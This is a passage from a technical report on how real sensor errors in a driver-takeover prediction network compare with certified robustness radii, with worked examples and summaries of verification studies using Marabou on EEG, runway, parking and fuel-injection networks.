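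Another program may treat the same pulse differently. The Embedded Heart Rate Analysis Toolkit's *Background* describes a version for small processors that also ignores an interval if it differs from the previous one by more than 350 ms. A beat 200 ms late produces intervals of 1,033 and 633 ms, which differ by 400 ms, so the embedded version would drop the second interval and the Python version would keep it. In *Acute Effect of Exercise with and without Cooperative Activities on Emotion Recognition*, a study of children, researchers used a third program, Kubios, to flag intervals more than 150 ms from the local mean and replace them with values from a smooth curve. A supplier who trains a network on features from one program and installs a different one in the car changes the network's input, even if the sensor is identical.

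### A lost channel filled with its mean

When software replaces missing data with the training mean, the size of the error depends on the driver. Standard scaling sets that mean to 0. If a channel is lost for the whole window, a feature that should be 1.5 standard deviations from the mean therefore shifts by 1.5, about 57 times the mean certified radius. The same fault causes almost no error for an average driver.

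Shorter losses matter too. If a fraction f of the readings is missing and the feature is the window's average, a feature with normalised value z moves by

f × |z|

With z = 1.5, this exceeds the radius of 0.0265 once f is above 1.8%. That is 0.18 seconds, or 11 of the eye tracker's 600 readings, so a long blink would be enough. A gap of 1.6 seconds, the average interruption in Shabani and Farhani's road recordings, moves the feature by 0.24, nine times the radius.

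Filling missing readings with the mean of the window's remaining readings distorts an average less, if the missing readings were similar to the others. But it reduces measures of spread, because the filled values do not vary. Pakdamanian and colleagues mention mean substitution both for the signals and for features that still had missing values, but they do not specify which mean they used for the signals.

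The filled-in value looks ordinary, so a check for implausible inputs will not find it. In the toy classifier from the first section, which outputs "slow" when 2z₁ + z₂ is above 2.6, a driver with a pupil feature of 1.5 and a speed feature of 0.5 scores 3.5 and is labelled "slow". If the tracker loses the pupils and the software fills in the mean, the score falls to 0.5 and the label changes to "medium", even though the driver has not become any faster. A separate input that records how much of each channel was missing would at least let the car treat such a prediction with caution.

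### A gaze offset near the edge of a region

A fixation is a period in which the gaze rests on one spot. DeepTake's features include the duration and sequence of fixations on the phone, tablet and monitor, so the software has to find the fixations and assign them to these regions.

Suppose a driver looks for one second at a word 0.5° inside the left edge of the tablet. If the tracker's readings are 1° too far left, they all land outside the tablet, and the tablet's count omits the fixation. If the offset is 0.5°, the readings lie along the edge and noise scatters them to both sides. If the readings are inside for 400 ms, outside for 200 ms and inside again for 400 ms, software that groups consecutive readings in a region will record two fixations of 400 ms.

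In a window with eight fixations of one second each, splitting one in this way raises the count to nine and lowers the mean duration from 1,000 to 867 ms. DeepTake's range for fixation duration is 100 to 1,500 ms, so the standard deviation is at most 700 ms and the change is at least 0.19 on the normalised scale, which is seven times the mean certified radius. The offset that causes this change is smaller than the best laboratory figure for the drivers' eye tracker.

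How often this happens depends on the size of the regions. A phone 7 cm wide, held 50 cm from the eyes, covers about 8°. A sideways offset of 1° moves the gaze readings for an eighth of its width outside the region. An offset of 2.86°, the median daytime error that Kunst and colleagues measured on the road, does so for more than a third. Vehlen, Standard and Domes (2022), in *How to choose the size of facial areas of interest*, simulated gaze at the eyes, nose and mouth of a face. The software assigned 96.7 to 100% of fixations to the correct feature when the mean error was 0.5°, but only 33.4 to 79.8% when it was 1.5°, even though each fixation was the average of one second of readings. When the region was the whole face, about 95% were correct even at 1.5°.

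Larger regions are therefore safer, but they can be too large. *A toolkit for wide-screen dynamic area of interest measurements* recommends a margin of 1° to 1.5° around each region and warns that larger margins can capture glances at something else. Vehlen and colleagues also simulated looks at the forehead, about 1.56° from the eyes. With regions of 2° radius, the software counted almost all of these looks as looks at the eyes, even when the tracker was accurate to 0.5°.

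Gaps can split fixations as well. A 40 ms gap in the middle of a 200 ms fixation leaves two pieces of 80 ms each. Software with a minimum duration of 60 ms counts two fixations, and software with a minimum of 100 ms counts none. If the gap lasts 20 ms and the software merges pieces less than 30 ms apart, it counts one. Hooge, Niehorster and colleagues (2022), in *Fixation classification*, found that minimum durations in the literature ranged from 40 to 230 ms and that many researchers did not report their limits. The DeepTake paper's method section names its eye-tracking software, iMotions, but gives no such limits.

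Hooge and colleagues conclude that the choice of detection algorithm matters little if the noise between successive readings is below 0.5° and the software then discards eye movements under 1° and fixations under 60 ms. In their recordings of people who talked and moved their heads, the noise was 0.89°. Above 0.5°, even the direction of the error depends on the algorithm. In *Noise-robust fixation detection in eye movement data*, Hessels, Niehorster and colleagues (2016) added noise to clean recordings and found that two algorithms detected fewer fixations as noise increased, while another detected more. Their own method, I2MC, detected a fairly constant number until the added noise exceeded 5°, but it works only on finished recordings, and a car has to process data as they arrive.

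### One fault moves several features

A missed heartbeat affects RMSSD, pNN50 and SDNN (the standard deviation of the intervals) together, because HeartPy computes all three from the same list of beats. Without the rejection rule, the missed beat in the example raises SDNN to about 250 ms, compared with a range of 45 to 75 ms in DeepTake's table, and adds two differences above 50 ms to the count used for pNN50. A gaze offset can change gaze position, fixation duration and the time to first fixation together. When the tracker loses the eyes for a whole window, mean filling sets all the standardised eye features to 0.

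The toy classifier shows why a deployer needs to record these connections. Suppose the errors in both features follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.03. At the input (1.0, 0.5), the score is 2.5 and the label flips if errors raise it by more than 0.1. Everything except the correlation stays the same:

| Relation between the two errors | Standard deviation of the score | Chance of a flip |
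|---|---|---|
| always equal | 0.090 | 13% |
| independent | 0.067 | 7% |
| always equal and opposite | 0.030 | 0.04% |

A list with one error size per feature would be the same in all three cases, so treating the features as independent can make the risk look too high or too low, depending on how the network weighs them.

### Injecting measured errors into raw signals

Formulas work for averages, but few people could derive the combined effect of an outlier limit, a gap filler and a fixation detector. It is easier to add realistic errors to recorded signals and run the software again. Hessels and colleagues provide a good model for this. They first measured what noise and data loss looked like in recordings of infants, who move a lot, and then added errors with the same characteristics to clean recordings of other participants. They reduced the clean data from 1,000 to 300 readings a second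 to match the infant recordings. For a takeover network, the procedure would be:

1. Choose recorded drives with the cleanest available raw signals and compute their feature vectors.
2. Draw a set of errors from the sensor measurements, such as one gaze offset for the whole drive, noise with its measured correlation over time, and gaps with their recorded lengths.
3. Add them to the raw signals before any filtering, and delete the readings in the gaps.
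4. Run the same software as in the car, with the scaling constants and fill values from training.
5. Subtract the clean feature vector from the new one, store the whole vector of differences, and repeat with new errors.

The scaling constants have to stay fixed. If an analyst recomputed the mean from the altered data, a constant pupil bias of 0.05 mm would raise the mean by the same amount and cancel out of the normalised feature.

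It also matters where in the pipeline a test adds noise. *Chaotic Dynamics-Regulated Topological Learning for Patient-Specific Preictal State Identification* (2026) tests a system that recognises the period before an epileptic seizure from brain signals. It adds noise and simulated artefacts to each window after standardising it, recomputes the features, and reports that accuracy stayed near 95%. The test therefore omits the effect of a raw error on the standardisation. Accuracy is also too coarse to compare with a certificate, because that comparison requires knowing how the features changed.

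Different sensor errors should be simulated together, because their effects do not simply add up. In tests by Hessels and colleagues, adding data loss alone left one algorithm's fixation count stable, but at the highest noise level the same increase in data loss quadrupled the count. Separate tests of noise and loss would have missed this. For pulse data, Rossi, Pedreschi and colleagues (2020), in *Error Estimation of Ultra-Short Heart Rate Variability Parameters*, simulated missing values to estimate the errors that movement causes in SDNN and RMSSD from wrist-worn devices.

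Recorded signals already contain some error, so adding the full error of the car's sensor would count part of it twice. If the recording has independent noise of 0.08 mm and the car's sensor has 0.10 mm, the analyst should add noise of √(0.10² − 0.08²) = 0.06 mm. No such correction exists for gaps, because nobody can restore readings that the original tracker lost.

The resulting distribution will often have two parts: in most runs the features barely move, and in a few they jump because a beat disappears or a fixation splits. If 95% of windows move by less than 0.01 and the other 5% by 1.5, the average movement is about 0.08, although no window moves by that amount. The analyst should therefore keep all the difference vectors and report how often the jumps occur and how large they are.

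Inserted gaps also need to fall during the shoulder checks and mirror glances in which a tracker tends to lose the eyes. Mean filling does the most harm then, because gaze is far from its usual position. The Virginia recordings probably contain few such glances, so gaps inserted at random would mostly replace ordinary values with other ordinary values. To estimate the error from mean filling, a deployer needs road recordings with a second tracker that can still follow the eyes when the first one loses them.

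## Comparing sensor noise with the certified ball

A deployer who knows how sensor errors change the feature vector can compare those changes with the certified radius. Containment means that an error stays inside the uniform ball, where the certificate guarantees the label. An error outside the ball may well leave the label unchanged, so the probability of leaving the ball can be much higher than the flip probability, which is the probability that the label changes. With the same noise and radius, errors can leave the ball 99.99% of the time and change the label only 3 times in 10 million.

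### How often noise stays inside the ball

Suppose the errors in the takeover network's 25 features are independent and follow a bell curve, each with standard deviation s on the normalised scale. The certified radius at the current input is r. A single feature stays within r with probability 2Φ(r/s) − 1, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The feature vector stays in the ball only if all 25 features do, so

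P(inside) = (2Φ(r/s) − 1)²⁵

| Noise in each feature | Chance that one feature stays inside | Chance that all 25 stay inside |
|---|---|---|
| s = r | 0.683 | 0.00007 |
| s = r/2 | 0.954 | 0.31 |
| s = r/3 | 0.9973 | 0.93 |
| s = r/4 | 0.99994 | 0.998 |

If the noise on each feature has a standard deviation of a third of the radius r, each feature stays within the radius 99.7% of the time. But a window has 25 features and leaves the ball if any one of them exceeds the radius, which happens in about one window in 15. To keep 99.9% of windows inside, the noise's standard deviation must be below r/4.1. At the verified network's mean radius of 0.0265, that limit is 0.0065, or 0.65% of each feature's standard deviation in the training data. For speed, the limit is at most 0.18 mph.

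Averaging can bring random noise close to this size, but not a bias. The next table compares errors from the earlier sections with the largest physical change that the mean radius could allow:

| Feature | Largest allowance | Error | Error ÷ allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering-wheel angle | 3.9° | 0.05° from rounding | 0.01 |
| Speed | 0.73 mph | 0.9 mph from worn tyres | 1.2 |
| Distance to right lane edge | 2.2 cm | 4 cm from a camera 3 cm too low | 1.8 |
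| Horizontal gaze position | 25 pixels | 66 pixels from a 1.0° offset on the monitor | 2.6 |
| Pupil size | 0.09 mm | 0.24 mm from a 20° viewing angle | 2.6 |
| Distance to hazard | 0.44 m | 2.1 m from a 100 ms delay | 4.8 |

Only the rounding error fits within its allowance. The allowances are upper bounds derived from DeepTake's printed feature ranges, so the true ratios of error to allowance are probably higher. If the error in even one feature exceeds its allowance, the whole vector falls outside the ball. Noise causes this occasionally, but a lowered camera causes it in every window until someone corrects it.

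### How often the label changes

A linear classifier shows how far containment and flip probability can diverge. Suppose the label changes once the weighted sum w₁z₁ + … + w₂₅z₂₅ has risen by the margin m. The certified radius is again the margin divided by the sum of the absolute weights:

r = m / (|w₁| + … + |w₂₅|)

Independent random errors partly cancel each other. They change the weighted sum by an amount with standard deviation s√(w₁² + … + w₂₅²), so the chance of a flip is

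P(flip) = Φ(−K · r/s), with K = (|w₁| + … + |w₂₅|) / √(w₁² + … + w₂₅²)

K depends on how evenly the classifier relies on its features. It is √25 = 5 if all weights have the same size and 1 if a single feature carries all the weight. If the noise in each feature equals the certified radius, the results are:

| Weights | Errors | Chance of staying inside | Chance of a flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| all equal | independent | 0.00007 | 3 in 10 million |
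| one feature has five times the weight of each other feature | independent | 0.00007 | 2 in 100,000 |
| one feature carries all the weight | independent | 0.00007 | 16% |
| any | one shared error that moves every feature the harmful way, or every feature the safe way | 0.68 | 16% |

The shared error stays inside the ball about 10,000 times as often as independent errors do, but in the equal-weight case it also flips the label more than 500,000 times as often. The probability that noise stays inside the ball is therefore a poor guide to the probability of a flip when the noise is comparable in size to the radius.

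Bias reduces the margin left for noise. If every feature has a constant bias of r/2 in the harmful direction, half the margin is gone, and the chance of a flip with equal weights rises from 3 in 10 million to 0.6%. A bias in one feature may matter much less. With equal weights, a gaze offset of 2.6 times the radius uses only a tenth of the margin, but a classifier that relied on gaze alone would flip whenever the offset was in the harmful direction.

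Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, prove a general version of this result. They scale up random noise until it changes the label with a chosen probability, then compare its size with the smallest worst-case change. When each feature's error is random within a fixed limit, the ratio of the two sizes is K, up to a constant factor. For a classifier whose weights point in a random direction, K approaches 0.8√d as the number of features d grows. K is about 4 for 25 features and about 44 for the 3,072 values of a small colour image. Worst-case certificates therefore understate tolerance to random noise far more for images than for a takeover network.

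The proof extends to nonlinear networks if the boundary between the labels is roughly flat near the input. Franceschi and colleagues tested the formula on VGG-19, a large image classifier, with 200 photographs and noise strong enough to change 1.5% of the labels. The formula accurately predicted the tolerable noise. They also treated rounding as random noise and predicted how coarsely they could round an image. Most images kept their label at three bits (eight levels) per value.

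Nobody seems to have checked whether the takeover network's boundaries are flat enough for the formula. Even if they are, the formula applies only near the input, so it can't be relied on for jumps as large as those from mean filling.

The formula also requires each input's own radius. Suppose half of the inputs have a radius of 0.003 and half have 0.05, so that the mean is 0.0265, and the classifier puts all its weight on one feature. Noise of 0.01 flips 38% of the labels in the first half and almost none in the second, or 19% overall. Putting the mean radius into the formula gives 0.4%. A supplier who reports only a mean radius therefore doesn't give the deployer enough information to estimate the flip rate, even for a linear classifier.

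### The case for a worst-case ball

A uniform ball can be used without modelling the noise. The certificate covers every error small enough to stay inside the ball, whether it comes from rounding, bias or delay, and however the errors combine. Correlation between errors raised the chance of a flip from 0.04% to 13% in the previous section's toy example, but it does not matter inside the ball. If a steering sensor rounds to the nearest 0.1° and the certified ball allows changes of a degree or more, the deployer can ignore rounding in that feature without measuring its distribution, provided that the other features also stay within their allowances.

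Defenders can also argue that the distance to the nearest error and the error rate in noise are closely linked. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from a linear classifier and Euclidean distance. If noise with standard deviation s causes errors at a rate μ, the nearest error lies at a distance of

−s · Φ⁻¹(μ)

An error rate of 1% at s = 0.1 therefore puts the nearest error 0.23 away. In an image with 3,072 values, a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away, 24 times as far. Ford and colleagues searched for nearby errors in real image classifiers, and most inputs were close to the line this formula predicts. Training that moved errors further away also tended to make the networks more tolerant of noise. Several published defences that later proved ineffective against attacks did not improve noise tolerance either.

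If that link holds, a larger certified radius should identify the better network. Certificates also seem to identify difficult inputs. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) trained six networks to recognise handwritten digits, each with a different method designed to make certification easier. At a radius of 0.1, 93 of the 10,000 test images had no certificate for any of the six networks. If the networks had failed independently, the expected number would have been close to zero. Driving situations without a certificate are therefore a sensible place for a deployer to look for problems, even if the radius has no clear physical meaning.

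### The case against it

Critics object to both the size and the shape of the ball. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, calls the limit on perturbation size contrived, since a system should also withstand changes that people can see. He points out that a slight rotation of an image hardly matters to a person but is large by the usual distance measures, while removing a few important edges is a small change that can alter what the image shows. Similarly, a split fixation can move a takeover feature far outside the ball without any change in the driver's state, while a much smaller change in another feature could reflect a real difference in attention.

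Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, add that a radius means little unless one knows the data around it. Within a distance of 2, there may be no other genuine inputs, or all of them. They warn that the word "guarantee" gives users a false sense of security and may lead them to neglect other protection. They accept that a partial improvement is still an improvement, but think that misunderstanding will outweigh the benefit. Some of their argument is weaker here because it concerns deliberate attacks, and sensor errors are not chosen to be the worst combination. But a deployer can misread a radius as easily as a security team can.

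*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) accepts that distance-based guarantees are useful against malicious threats. But it argues that many other applications have to cope with real-world changes in the data, and that a proof is only as relevant as the property it covers.

The ball may also contain changes that ought to alter the answer. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) re-evaluates leading robust image classifiers on only those changes in a uniform ball that are also small under a direction-dependent measure, which is meant to separate safe changes from unsafe ones. All the robustness scores rose, so the uniform ball had understated the classifiers' robustness to changes that are safe by this measure.

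The linear formula gives another argument against ranking networks by radius. Suppose network A has a certified radius of 0.02 and equal weights, while network B has a radius of 0.03 but relies on one feature. The noise in each feature is 0.02. If the errors are independent, A's prediction flips 3 times in 10 million and B's flips 6.7% of the time, despite B's larger radius. If a single shared error moves every feature in the harmful direction, A's prediction flips 16% of the time and B's still flips 6.7% of the time, so the radius gives the right order. Ranking by radius works well when errors line up with the worst case, but it can be badly wrong when they are independent.

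For the takeover network, the defenders' argument works for rounding and well-averaged noise, but not for gaze offsets, delays or lost eye data, which exceed the average certified radius. Experiments would be needed to determine how much harm these larger errors do.

### Brain-signal decoders under attack and under noise

Bindra tested networks that use electrical signals from the scalp to recognise which of four movements a person is imagining. For each of nine people, he trained the networks on one recording session and tested them on another. EEGNet, a network with 2,484 parameters, was right 59.4% of the time without any disturbance, compared with 25% for guessing. When Bindra searched for the most harmful changes within a budget of 0.25, accuracy fell by 25.7 percentage points, to about 34%. The certificate, a bound on how far the network's outputs could move, held for all nine people.

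An output bound guarantees that the label will not change only if the margin is large enough, and Bindra found no correctly classified input with a large enough margin at any budget above zero. A deployer who had asked for a label certificate would not have been falsely reassured, because no correctly classified input would have been certified. But the bound was very loose, so this result does not show that every input was fragile.

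His tests with ordinary disturbances are closer to the problem of sensor noise:

| Disturbance | Severity | Loss of accuracy (percentage points) | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.10 | 2.7 | 16% |
| Random noise | 0.25 | 16.2 | 47% |
| Random noise | 0.50 | 30.9 | 69% |
| Lost channels | 0.10 | 15.6 | 42% |
| Lost channels | 0.50 | 28.7 | 65% |
| Amplitude scaling | 0.50 | 29.6 | 64% |
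| Time shift | 32 | 1.7 | 12% |

The strongest noise and the loss of many channels did more harm than the attack at a budget of 0.25, although neither was designed to deceive the network. Even at the mildest noise level, 16% of predictions changed while accuracy fell by only 2.7 points, because some changes replaced one wrong answer with another and some corrected a mistake. A deployer comparing a test with a label certificate should therefore count changed labels and not rely on accuracy.

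Bindra applied all these disturbances after standardising each stretch of signal, and he describes them as tests of the network's input, not of a whole device. The order matters a great deal for amplitude. If a faulty amplifier halved the raw signal, standardisation would divide by a standard deviation that was also halved, so the fault would cancel out and the 29.6-point loss could not occur. Lost channels and noise would not cancel, but filtering could increase or reduce their effect. The table is good evidence that ordinary disturbances can harm a decoder, but it does not reliably show how much harm a real headset's faults would do.

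### Worst-case noise and brightness on the runway

*Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024), a study with Airbus, compares a uniform ball with more realistic image changes on the same network. It applies Marabou to a prototype that sorts small grey-scale images into aircraft, vehicles, people and empty scenes. The researchers examined only the 1,145 of 1,342 test images that the network classified correctly.

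The "noise" perturbation changed each of the 1,024 pixels independently by up to a limit, so the allowed changes formed a uniform ball. The brightness perturbation changed all pixels by the same amount. To encode this for Marabou, the network was given one extra input, the brightness shift, connected equally to every pixel. The contrast perturbation multiplied each pixel's difference from a fixed mean value by a common factor.

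Marabou finished the noise and brightness analysis for 1,097 images:

| Permitted change | Images proved robust | Images with a counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness shift up to 0.1 | 1,073 | 24 |
| Brightness shift up to 0.5 | 958 | 139 |
| Each pixel up to 0.05 | 235 | 325 |
| Each pixel up to 0.1 | 14 | 829 |
| Each pixel up to 0.2 | 2 | 1,087 |

The images missing from a row had no conclusive result. When the contrast changed by up to 10%, the network also kept its label for 1,103 of the 1,145 correctly classified images.

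Every brightness shift of up to 0.1 is inside the uniform ball of radius 0.1. The ball's certificates guarantee the label under such a shift for only 14 images, although Marabou proved it for 1,073. The certificates gave no false assurance, but they missed nearly all of the robustness to changing light. A brightness shift is an error shared by all pixels, yet it did little harm here. A shared error is dangerous only if it pushes the features in directions to which the network is sensitive, and the effects of raising every pixel together probably largely cancelled.

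Elboher and colleagues conclude that the classifier is considerably more vulnerable to noise than to brightness or contrast, and mention thermal and electronic noise in cameras as sources. The proofs do not support that conclusion for real camera noise, because Marabou searched for the worst combination of 1,024 pixel changes, whereas a camera produces a random one. If the network behaved like a linear classifier with equal weights, it could tolerate random noise about 32 times as large as the worst-case change. Tests with recorded camera noise would be needed to show whether such noise affects the classifier more than changes in brightness do.

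Marabou proved 988 images robust to a brightness shift of up to 0.4 and 235 robust to independent pixel changes of up to 0.05, but only 69 robust to both together. A deployer therefore can't infer robustness to a realistic mixture of errors from separate certificates for each kind.

### A parking agent with noisy distance readings

*Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, by Bellotti, Berta and colleagues at the University of Genoa, uses Marabou on random noise instead of a ball. The researchers studied a network that parks a simulated Audi. It receives 61 distance readings from a laser scanner and some vehicle signals, and controls the throttle, brake and steering. For each of three situations with a risk of collision, the researchers defined two dangerous actions, such as strong acceleration with a sharp left turn. The network took none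 of these actions when the readings were exact.

They then disturbed the distance readings with either Gaussian noise, which changed them by random amounts, or pixel noise, which replaced some of them, as raindrops or a failed sensor element might. They ran each test 1,000 times and counted how often the network's output met the definition of a dangerous action. In the worst case they describe, Gaussian noise produced strong acceleration to the left in 11% of runs.

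In almost every test, dangerous actions became more common as the noise grew and then less common, because the network increasingly left the car standing still. Bellotti and colleagues suggest that the network had learned caution from heavy penalties for collisions during training. They add that a stationary car could safely ask the driver to take over. Certifying a larger ball is never easier than certifying a smaller one at the same input, so a radius cannot describe a system that becomes safer again when the noise gets worse.

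The takeover network has no output for standing still. The closest equivalent would be heavy noise pushing its predictions towards "slow", which would make the car request the takeover earlier. Grese and Pasareanu's targeted certificates do not show which label the network tends to give when its inputs are badly wrong.

The 11% is a count from sampled noise, so it is not a guarantee, even though Marabou was used. Bellotti and colleagues leave verifying whole ranges of inputs to future work. Marabou seems to have checked one noisy input at a time, which gives the same information as running the network on that input. The noise levels are also in normalised units, on a scale from −1 to 1, and the strongest Gaussian noise had a standard deviation above 1. Without a conversion to metres, we cannot tell which laser scanner's noise would cause dangerous actions 11% of the time.

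### Do certified networks withstand natural corruptions?

If worst-case robustness carried over to ordinary faults, a deployer could choose a network by its certificates and expect it to handle errors outside the certified ball. Researchers have tested whether robustness carries over in this way, but mostly on images, with fog, blur, snow or changed contrast instead of sensor errors.

The early results were mixed. Ford and colleagues found that training on worst-case changes improved the average score across 15 corruptions but made accuracy much worse on some of them. Under the most severe contrast change, accuracy was 55.3%, compared with 85.7% for an ordinarily trained network. On *MNIST-C* (2019), a set of corrupted handwritten digits, three networks trained to resist worst-case changes had a lower average accuracy than an ordinary network.

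*Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (2021) examines networks that take a vote over many noisy copies of each input, a method that provides a certificate with high probability. Despite the certificates, the networks' performance fell drastically under low-frequency corruptions, which change large areas of an image together. Such corruptions are more like slipped glasses or a tilted camera than random noise, because many readings are wrong in the same way.

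Mao and colleagues obtained better results with newer training methods. Training for certification raised the ratio of accuracy on the corrupted digits to accuracy on clean ones for every type of corruption except brightness. The gains varied widely, and the networks with the best certified accuracy were not reliably the best on corrupted images. Training for certification can also greatly reduce ordinary accuracy. On small colour photographs with a permitted change of 8/255 per value, the most accurate of their certifiable networks was right 54% of the time, compared with 91% for a network trained in the ordinary way. A supplier who enlarged the ball in this way could deliver a network that makes more mistakes on clean data than sensor noise would have caused in the original.

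Training on realistic errors may be a better use of the effort. In *From Snow to Rain*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026) trained traffic-sign classifiers on snow and rain generated by a learned model. These classifiers consistently did better in snow and rain than ones trained on ordinary images or on worst-case changes. The best method searched for the most harmful realistic weather, but random realistic weather worked almost as well and needed less computation. Neither method provides a certificate. According to *MNIST-C*, testing on the same corruptions used in training also overstates robustness to unfamiliar ones. This is less of a concern for a deployer who has measured the car's sensor errors, but the deployer still needs to keep some recordings, drivers and faults out of the training data.

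Random variation in training is another reason not to choose a network by small differences in certified robustness. Training starts from random weights, which are determined by a number called the seed. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compares networks that differ only in their seed. Their certified robustness varied by more than the improvements many papers report for new methods. Networks that did well on one test set usually did well on another when the task was handwritten digits, but the correlation was weak for images of frost on Mars.

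The certificates of a network already in use remain valid despite the variation, since its weights are fixed. But the variation also means that a supplier can train many copies, report the one with the best certified results, and deliver a network that is no better than the rest on a different group of drivers. A deployer can guard against this by asking how many copies the supplier trained and having the chosen one certified again on recordings not used to choose it.

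## Certifying a set of perturbations that fits the sensors

A deployer who has measured the sensor errors does not have to accept a uniform ball. A verifier can prove the same property over a set with the shape of those errors, which leaves out changes that the sensors never produce and can include larger ones that they do. The main options, roughly in order of effort, are:

| Perturbation set | What the deployer must know | What the proof requires |
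|---|---|---|
| Box with separate limits | the smallest and largest error of each feature | a verifier that accepts a different range for each input |
| Linear constraints or an ellipsoid | how errors in different features are related | constraints that link several inputs |
| Maximal box | nothing until the final comparison with the sensors | many repeated proofs for each input |
| Smoothed ellipsoid | the largest error of each feature | thousands of runs of the network, but no verifier |
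| Physical parameter | an equation that links the fault to the features | an extra input tied to the others |
| Raw signal | the possible errors of individual readings | feature extraction in a form that the verifier can process |

### A separate limit for each feature

The simplest alternative gives each feature its own lower and upper limit:

aᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ − xᵢ ≤ bᵢ

Here x is the correct feature vector and x′ is the one the network receives. The uniform ball is the special case in which every lower limit is −r and every upper limit is r. For a categorical feature such as lane type, both limits are zero. If the car might confuse two lane types, a second query with the other value covers that error without including the meaningless values between them.

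The limits below for the takeover example come from the error sizes in the earlier sections. Each of these errors can last for a whole 10-second window, so averaging does not reduce them. The normalised limits assume that each feature's values are spread evenly over its range in DeepTake.

| Feature | Cause of error | Physical limits | Normalised limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | worn tyres | 0 to +0.9 mph | 0 to +0.057 |
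| Steering-wheel angle | rounding | ±0.05° | ±0.0006 |
| Distance to right lane edge | camera 3 cm too low | 0 to +4 cm | 0 to +0.083 |
| Distance to left lane edge | camera 3 cm too low | 0 to +4 cm | 0 to +0.078 |
| Horizontal gaze position | 1.0° offset on the monitor | ±66 pixels | ±0.12 |
| Pupil size | viewing angle up to 20° | −0.24 to 0 mm | −0.12 to 0 |
| Distance to hazard | 100 ms delay | 0 to +2.1 m | 0 to +0.22 |
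| Lane type | none permitted | fixed | 0 |

Only the gaze limit rests on a measurement. It is an average error, so a real limit would have to be larger.

A uniform ball that contained this box would need a radius of 0.22, about eight times the verified network's mean certified radius. It would also allow an error of 19° in the steering-wheel angle, the feature the network is most sensitive to, while the box allows only 0.05°. A proof over the box might therefore succeed where one over the ball would fail, but nobody seems to have tried this on the takeover network.

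One-sided limits can make a large difference. In physical units, the toy classifier outputs "slow" when 4p + 0.1s is above 20.6, where p is the pupil size in millimetres and s the speed in mph. The driver with 4.0 mm pupils at 45 mph scores 20.5. Suppose the camera can read the pupils up to 0.24 mm too small but never too large, and the speed reading can be up to 0.9 mph too high but never too low. The highest possible score is

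4 × 4.0 + 0.1 × 45.9 = 20.59

and the label holds. With symmetric limits of the same size, the score could reach 21.55 and the label would flip. On the normalised scale, the one-sided box allows a pupil error of 0.48, although the largest uniform ball at this input has a radius of only 0.033.

The box in this example assumes that the camera never reads the pupils too large, which is not quite true of any real camera. The score is now 0.01 below the threshold, so a reading 0.0025 mm too large would flip the label. Random noise left after averaging can easily be that large (about 0.004 mm in the earlier calculation). A one-sided limit therefore needs a small allowance for noise on the other side, and with that allowance this proof would fail.

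The limits of the box also depend on whether it is built around a true value or a recorded reading. If the sensor reads up to 0.9 mph too high, a box around the true speed must extend 0.9 mph above it, while a box around the reading must extend 0.9 mph below it. Confusing the two is harmless when the limits are symmetric, but easy to overlook when a team moves to one-sided limits.

A single box is a poor fit for errors that change feature values abruptly. For example, mean filling can set all the standardised eye features to 0. A box stretching from the driver's real values to 0 would include many combinations that never occur. A better approach is to verify two smaller boxes, one around the undisturbed vector and one with the eye features fixed at 0, and to require the original label throughout both.

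### The fuel-injection sensor

In *Neural Network Virtual Sensors for Fuel Injection Quantities with Provable Performance Specifications* (2020), Wong, Schneider and colleagues applied separate limits to the inputs of a virtual sensor at Bosch. This virtual sensor was a neural network that estimated the amount of fuel injected into an engine from other measurements. It had a single hidden layer of 32 ReLU units because it had to fit on an engine controller. Its inputs were a series of readings from one sensor and a single reading from another, all scaled to between 0 and 1. Based on the noise they observed in the sensors, the researchers allowed an error of 1% in each reading of the series and 0.1% in the single reading.

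The network outputs a quantity, so the proofs limit its relative error. These are the averages over 1,000 test inputs:

| Training method | Error without noise | Error with random noise from the box | Proved worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.6% | 8.8% | 45.6% |
| With random noise added | 6.8% | 7.9% | 35.1% |
| Against the worst case | 10.8% | 10.9% | 16.5% |

To train against the worst case, Wong and colleagues computed lower and upper bounds on the network's output over the box and adjusted the weights to reduce the larger of the two possible errors. An exact solver then took 15 to 20 minutes per network to compute the worst-case errors in the table. The faster bounds from training gave almost the same figure as the solver for the network trained against the worst case (16.8%), but a looser one for the ordinary network (50.1%).

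The 16.5% holds only for noise within the limits and only as an average over these test inputs, although the paper describes it as a guarantee under any sensor noise. The average worst case was 34.5% for the smallest fuel quantities and 9.1% for the largest. Wong and colleagues do not explain how they derived the limits from the observed noise, so it is unclear how often a real reading would exceed them.

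The worst case remained unlikely even with a box fitted to the sensors. Random noise from that box raised the ordinary network's error only to 8.8%, which is lower than the network trained against the worst case had without noise. That training is therefore worthwhile only if sensor errors can combine in a harmful direction, as they might with a shared bias.

Robust training reduces accuracy less if the guarantee is needed for only part of the output range. Wong and colleagues also trained a network to be robust only for the upper 40% of fuel quantities, where accuracy matters most. In that range, its ordinary error was 3% and its proved worst-case error was 10.7%, compared with 2.7% and 17.8% after ordinary training. The equivalent for a takeover network would be to concentrate the guarantee on slow drivers.

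Later researchers have developed more flexible perturbation sets, mostly for images and network traffic. The methods below do not use limits based on measured sensor noise, so the fuel-injection study is still the closest precedent for a deployer who wants to base limits on such measurements.

### Errors that occur together

A box lets every error take its worst value at once. If the deployer knows how the errors are related, linear constraints can cut off the corners that never occur. Each constraint limits a weighted sum of the errors:

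c₁(x′₁ − x₁) + … + c₂₅(x′₂₅ − x₂₅) ≤ d

Marabou accepts such constraints, and the windy-road query in the section on physical units already combined two inputs in this way.

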